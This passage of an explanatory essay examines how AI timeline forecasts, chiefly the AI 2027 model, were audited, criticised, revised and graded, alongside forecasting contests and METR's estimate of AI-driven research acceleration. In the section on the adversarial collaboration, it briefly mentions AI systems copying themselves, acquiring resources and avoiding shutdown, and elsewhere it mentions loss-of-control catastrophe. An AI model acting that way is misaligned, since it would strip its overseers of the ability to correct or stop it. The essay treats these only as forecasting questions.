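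The forecasters argued in response to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. With α at 10%, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years instead of 45 months. This change removes the absurd result, but it also shows that the model omitted a link between the starting horizon and the first doubling time, which did no harm as long as everyone started from 15 minutes.

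titotal most disliked the model's accelerating curve, and had shown that it fitted METR's past data badly. After the forecasters corrected their calculation of how much AI helps, that curve fitted much better and the exponential curve fitted worse. The forecasters admit that this was partly luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

### How others judged the exchange

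The economist Tyler Cowen called the critique excellent and the authors' first reply "not very good". In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), he thought the exchange vindicated his long-standing view that arguments about AI catastrophe need formal modelling and traditional peer review.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had too little uncertainty and that the nanosecond test exposed a fault. He suggested letting the acceleration begin only at horizons of several minutes. But he thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics, which no forecast of advanced AI could meet, and he pointed out that people have to make decisions anyway. He also rejected Cowen's conclusion, arguing that a detailed public critique followed by corrections is a form of peer review and, in his view, works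 better than the traditional one.

The model's history partly supports both of them. The errors went uncorrected for two months while almost a million people visited the website, and a reviewer who ran the code backwards could have caught one of them before publication. But AI 2027's many reviewers missed the errors because nobody had assigned them to attack this part. A journal would have helped only if it had chosen a reviewer willing to do what titotal did, which took a great deal of unpaid time. titotal decided to do it only after the forecast had become popular, so a less popular forecast with the same mistakes might never be audited.

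The response essay *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the technical criticisms but disputes titotal's advice not to base important decisions on such a model. Someone who ignores AI when planning a career is also relying on a forecast, though an unstated one. This is a good reason to publish imperfect models, but it doesn't help readers decide how much to trust a particular model, which was the purpose of the audit.

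### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Some funders have paid outsiders to attack their beliefs directly. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for three statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable mental work. The Future Fund offered $500,000 for any published analysis that moved one of them to a stated threshold:

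| Statement | Future Fund's probability | Thresholds for a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will build AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| Developers will build AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% |
| Loss of control causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% |

Publishing the thresholds in advance was a good idea because it would have let everyone see whether the entries changed the fund's views. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the fund had awarded these prizes. Open Philanthropy wrote soon afterwards that the competition was probably over, and announced a smaller one of its own so that entrants' work would not be wasted.

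Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest asked about the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070 (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023). It attracted 135 entries and awarded $225,000 to six winners. Judges looked for considerations that changed their beliefs, but they did not endorse every conclusion and valued some entries for clearly explaining a view they rejected (Schukraft, 2023).

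The contest seems to have changed few forecasts. One of the organisers at Open Philanthropy (2023) told a reader who asked about its influence that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Outsiders can't measure the change more precisely without published probabilities from before and after the contest.

The $1,000 in bounties and the $225,000 in prizes rewarded criticism of different things, so it would be unfair to conclude that the bounties achieved more. Johnson and titotal had a specific model with code they could run, and a mistake in code is hard to deny. The contest entrants were disputing a general view of the world. For example, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing that low real interest rates showed that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, but a judge could find that argument interesting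 and still think the markets were wrong.

### Bringing opponents together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran one on AI risk and published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Over about two months they read each other's arguments, discussed them and updated their forecasts. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk.

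| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group moved slightly towards the other, but a gap of about 20 percentage points remained. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on the participants' own answers, learning the result would narrow the gap by about one percentage point on average.

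The sceptics and the worried group disagreed mainly about the longer term and how to reason about events without precedent. Misunderstandings and different expectations for the next few years mattered less. Sceptics generally expected slower change and wanted strong evidence before predicting an extreme outcome. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

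This method located the disagreement but did little to reduce it. It probably suits timeline forecasts better, because many of their assumptions, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, can be measured within a year or two. The study cannot show whether either group became more accurate, since nobody will know the outcome for decades.

### Checklists for auditors

An auditor needs somewhere to start. Saltelli and colleagues, whose work on sensitivity analysis the previous section described, also proposed "sensitivity auditing", which extends the examination from a model's numbers to how people built it and why they use it. Their checklist has seven rules. Applied to the AI 2027 model, it would have pointed to most of the faults that titotal found:

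| Rule, in brief | Where it leads in the AI 2027 model |
|---|---|
| Check whether people are using the model for show | A chart that did not come from the model |
| Hunt for unstated assumptions | No link between the starting horizon and the doubling time |
| Look for uncertainty that someone has understated or exaggerated | A fixed 10% reduction in each doubling time |
| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | The large effect of changing that 10% |
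| Be transparent | A curve described without an equation |
| Calculate the right thing | Whether horizons on METR's tasks say when AI can replace programmers |
| Explore all the uncertain assumptions together | Several growth curves that fit the same data |

The table uses faults that people already know about, which makes this match less impressive. An auditor working from the same rules in April 2025 could have spent weeks on harmless assumptions. The checklist also would not have led straight to the mistake about AI's help, which titotal found by running the code. Saltelli and colleagues supported their rules with case studies but did not test whether audited models make better predictions.

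Intelligence agencies use a shorter procedure called the key assumptions check. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) tells analysts to write down their current conclusion, list every stated and unstated premise it needs, and ask of each why it must be true and what information would undermine it. The primer's example is the hunt for the Washington-area sniper in 2002. Investigators initially assumed the sniper was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The killers were two Black men in a blue car. Writing down "white van" as an assumption might have led the police to concentrate less on vans, though it would not have revealed the right car.

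A forecasting team can do a key assumptions check in an afternoon. But people checking their own assumptions are likely to defend the ones they have relied on longest, rather than challenge them as an adversary would.

### Experiments on accuracy

Intelligence agencies adopted such procedures without much evidence that they work. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found in a RAND Corporation report that American agencies had made little systematic effort to evaluate structured analytic techniques.

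One of the few controlled tests had disappointing results. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 intelligence analysts to estimate probabilities in a problem with a known correct answer. Half had just learned analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and score how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. Those using the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method.

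A simple statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the mean error by 61%. The study shows that analysts can get better at handling evidence without getting better at forecasting. It doesn't show that assumptions checks are useless, because the technique the researchers tested is not an assumptions check.

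Experiments on devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against a proposal, are more encouraging. Schwenk (1990) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique generally made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. Many of these experiments used students and business problems whose answers came within hours, so they are weak evidence about forecasts that look years ahead.

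A critic who sincerely disagrees may be more useful than one who plays devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter to groups that had a member playing devil's advocate. People produced more and better solutions when the dissent was sincere. If this carries over to forecasting, a team should look for someone like titotal, who actually thought the model was bad, before asking a colleague to pretend.

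None of these studies measured whether an audit makes an AI forecast more accurate, and the AI 2027 case can't show this either. The corrections moved the forecast date of a superhuman coder later, but the authors' more recent forecasts have moved it earlier again. If a superhuman coder does arrive in 2027, correcting real errors will have made the model's median less accurate, because those errors were offsetting others that pushed the date too late. O'Neill and Desai found similar offsetting errors in energy forecasts.

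Forecasters could test whether audits improve forecasts by using questions that can be answered within a year. Suppose 20 teams each predict next year's time horizons, training compute and AI company revenue, and publish their models. An organiser picks ten teams at random and pays one critic per team to attack its model, then lets all 20 teams revise their forecasts. A year later, the organiser compares how much the two groups' revisions reduced their errors. The unaudited teams are needed because teams would also revise their forecasts in response to news. At the $500 the AI Futures Project paid each critic, the ten audits would cost $5,000, though critics asked to spend as long as titotal did would probably want more.

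## How AI forecasts fared after their assumptions were published

The AI Futures Project has published its models and inputs, paid people to criticize them, and publicly revised its forecast dates, so its record since 2025 is one of the few tests of whether these practices make AI forecasts more accurate.

### Four sets of dates in a year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to the summary in *Introducing AI 2027*. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

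The group has since published four sets of dates. The first three rows below are for the Automated Coder (AC) and the last is for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, with less help from AI before it automates coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster |
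| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as evidence |
| November 2026 | 2027 (SAR) | 2027 (SAR) | METR's report on Anthropic |

The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Kokotajlo told a reader that the change was smaller with his own settings, from about 2027 to 2029.

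In April, Kokotajlo's median moved about 18 months earlier, and changes to two inputs can account for nearly all of that. AI Futures Project reports that he cut the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, because METR's new task set showed a faster trend and new models had kept up with it. Each doubling then takes 27% less time, which shortens a wait of nearly four years by about a year. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need, after one model impressed him, and this accounts for roughly another six months.

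The August update relied more on uplift, which meant deciding how far to trust AI company employees' reports of their own productivity. In surveys at Anthropic, reported coding uplift had risen from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months. After correcting for an unusually strong model, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the uplift in excess of 1 was doubling every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo instead used a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. He gave weight to a METR study that had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought those figures were too low. He also partly deferred to colleagues who expected slower growth.

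These discounts delayed the forecast by about a year. With the survey's figures, uplift takes about nine months to rise from 4 to 20, the level he thought full automation required, so coding is fully automated around May 2027. His own figures gave May 2028. Anyone could see this choice because he had published both the evidence and the values he took from it.

Kokotajlo found it reassuring that his forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledged that they might have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

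All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier. If forecasters make full use of their evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the group was reacting too slowly.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

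The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only one way of analysing the data. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 after allowing for other uncertainties.

METR offers two explanations for why the estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

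Outsiders could not have made the main estimate, because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in the spring of 2026, with no change in the rate before or after it. That reading does not hold once the unreleased models are included.

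Lorica notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what it could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

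Tadepalli argues that METR did not rule out another cause, more compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. A model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without extra help from AI. Tadepalli estimates AI's contribution as a factor of 1.10 to 1.12, assuming it helps Anthropic's researchers about as much as OpenAI's researchers say it helps them.

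Multiplying the two contributions gives nearly 1.4, the same as METR's estimate with all developers included. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast its experimental compute grew, and Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher. But it shows that the public evidence is also compatible with a much smaller role for AI than METR guessed.

### The speed-up the model considered unlikely

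Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, that speed-up had less than a 4% chance. METR's estimates imply roughly the same figure, since adding 80% of the 0.9 excess over the old pace gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

To see why the model found this so unlikely, it helps to work out how much faster researchers would have to be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a method with two steps:

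1. Better algorithms are only part of progress, and growth in training compute supplies the rest. If algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up requires algorithms to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast.
2. Research also needs experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute stays on trend, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four- to sixfold.

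In August, Kokotajlo had estimated coding uplift at 2. Even if AI had helped as much with all other research, the amount by which uplift exceeded 1 would have had to double about twice in three months, whereas he had assumed that each doubling took five months.

Cotra applies the same reasoning to a twofold speed-up, and adds that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. She concludes that researchers may need to work about ten times as fast, which is close to the 12-fold figure that Anthropic's staff reported. The August discount on such reports therefore looks mistaken if METR is right about AI's share, but sensible if Tadepalli is right about experimental compute.

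The AI Futures Project considered both wrong input values and faults in the model's structure, but drew no strong conclusions. One of its leading candidate explanations concerns AI coding that is nearly, but not fully, automated. The August update had already mentioned two other weaknesses. Its data on compute and other inputs dated from the previous December, and largely left out a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements that could push progress in 2026 above the trend. Both could help explain faster progress overall, but not why most of it should be attributed to AI.

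For its new forecast, the group kept the model and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median date of February 2027 for SAR. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because simulations that pass both tests usually have slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

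Filtering a model's simulations in this way is risky when it keeps fewer than one in 25, because the ones it keeps have extreme input values. If the model was wrong because its equations leave something out, those values only compensate for the omission and may give poor predictions for 2027.

### Whether the revised model was worse

The December 2025 model was better tested than its predecessor, but it assumed less early help from AI. Eleven months later, METR found much more help than the model had predicted, so lowering that assumption may have made the model less accurate.

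The case is less clear when the two dates in 2026 are considered separately. By the proportions above, the 1.5-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress that AI 2027 assumed for early 2026 corresponds to an overall speed-up of 1.25 to 1.33. If the true figure in May was only 1.2, lowering the estimate in December was right. But the speed-up then apparently rose to 1.7 within six months, so its excess over 1 doubled about every 3.3 months. On this reading, the revised model had a better starting level, but its growth rate was too low.

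The old model's figures were also higher partly because of the coding mistake that titotal found, which exaggerated AI's help. If that model turns out to have predicted late 2026 more accurately, the mistake will be part of the reason.

Lifland's personal forecast raises the same difficulty. He had set his original median later than the AI 2027 model's to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026 he thought events had justified this, so he also set his new forecast later than the new model's, though by less. Three months later he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. If METR's figures are right, correcting for the last error made the next one larger, as happened with the Energy Information Administration's oil forecasts.

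Other well-informed people also missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research in July, a month before the August forecast. Part of the error may therefore have come from a lack of private data, which more care with published assumptions could not have replaced.

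### Grading AI 2027

Nobody can score the forecast dates yet, because AI has not reached the milestones. The AI 2027 scenario also contained many predictions about the years before them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. These are some of the results:

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
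|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening over the course of 2027.

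By August the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%. Newer data raised it, but the authors had also removed some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of the benchmark predictions had been a clear miss, as the table shows, so the two grades aren't strictly comparable.

The result for METR's time horizons also depends heavily on which forecast they are compared with. At 80% success, the horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken chart on the AI 2027 website. The December model would have scored between the two, predicting somewhat faster growth than occurred. It would have done no better than the older model's central path on a quantity that people can already check.

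Uplift was among the worst results in February, at 17% of the predicted pace, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level. By November, the speed-up they inferred from METR's report was five months ahead of the scenario. Real work inside AI companies suggests the opposite, since Naam calculates that AI 2027 implies task lengths 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's. Averaging the grades hides such disagreements, and the forecast for SAR depends on which measure better reflects progress in research.

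### Forecasters who gave reasons

Larger groups of forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts explained their forecasts in writing and tried to persuade one another. The institute later scored the questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 2.3%, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

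In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same order in the following years. Over 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if given six to 18 months to come true.

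The errors went in both directions. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

None of this shows that giving reasons made forecasts more accurate. The tournament's organisers asked every participant for reasons, so there was no comparison group that wasn't asked. Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison, but they have private information. Also, anyone who tends to predict rapid progress will look skilful during a period of rapid progress.

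Todd's own forecast identified the right causes of AI progress but underestimated their combined effect. In March 2025 he argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools for agents would all keep improving AI until 2028. So far they have, but the capabilities he predicted for the end of 2026 were too modest.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in 2025, could eventually provide better evidence. It surveys experts every month and collects their reasons, so researchers can study whether particular arguments are associated with smaller forecast errors. Many of its questions extend to 2030 or later.

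### What a fair test would need

An organiser could test whether publishing assumptions improves accuracy by assigning forecasters to two groups at random, as in the trial of audits proposed earlier. Half would keep a public register of their assumptions, and the rest would publish only their forecasts.

The groups would have to be fairly large. A standard approximation for the number of forecasters in each group is

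number per group = 16 × (spread of errors between forecasters ÷ difference to detect)²

An 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16 × (spread of errors ÷ difference in average error)² forecasters in each group. If the spread is half the average error and registers reduce errors by a fifth, each group needs 16 × (0.5 ÷ 0.2)² = 100 forecasters. With ten in each group, as in the audit trial, the organiser could reliably detect only a reduction of about 60% or more. The AI Futures Project has a handful of authors who read one another's work, so its record can't show whether registers reduce errors, whether or not its forecast dates prove accurate.

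The questions would have to be answerable within a year or two. The organiser should fix the list, the weights and the sources before anyone forecasts, which would prevent the kind of change that affected the August grade for AI 2027. Forecasters should also give probabilities, which can be graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. If an event happened, someone who gave it 4% would score 0.92, and someone who gave it 30% would score 0.49.

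The 1.7-fold speed-up would have been a good question of this kind, because it bears directly on when AI will automate research. But scoring it requires an agreed figure, and METR's range is wide enough that the speed-up may not have been that large. If the total speed-up were 1.3 and AI accounted for 80% of the excess over 1, AI's contribution would be only 1.24. An independent assessor with access to the companies' private data would have to settle such questions by a method chosen in advance.

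Rerunning archived models could settle the narrower dispute about the December 2025 revision. The AI Futures Project keeps dated copies of its authors' forecasts. An analyst could use the April 2025 and December 2025 models to predict the speed-up for November 2026, running each model once with its published inputs and once with companies' actual compute, staff numbers and early speed-up.

If the December model still predicted too little with correct inputs, the error would be in its equations, but if it came close, the error would be in the lower assumption about early help or another input. Changing the inputs one at a time, in different orders, would show which input was responsible. The analyst should also run the April 2025 model with and without its coding mistake to find out how much of any success was luck.
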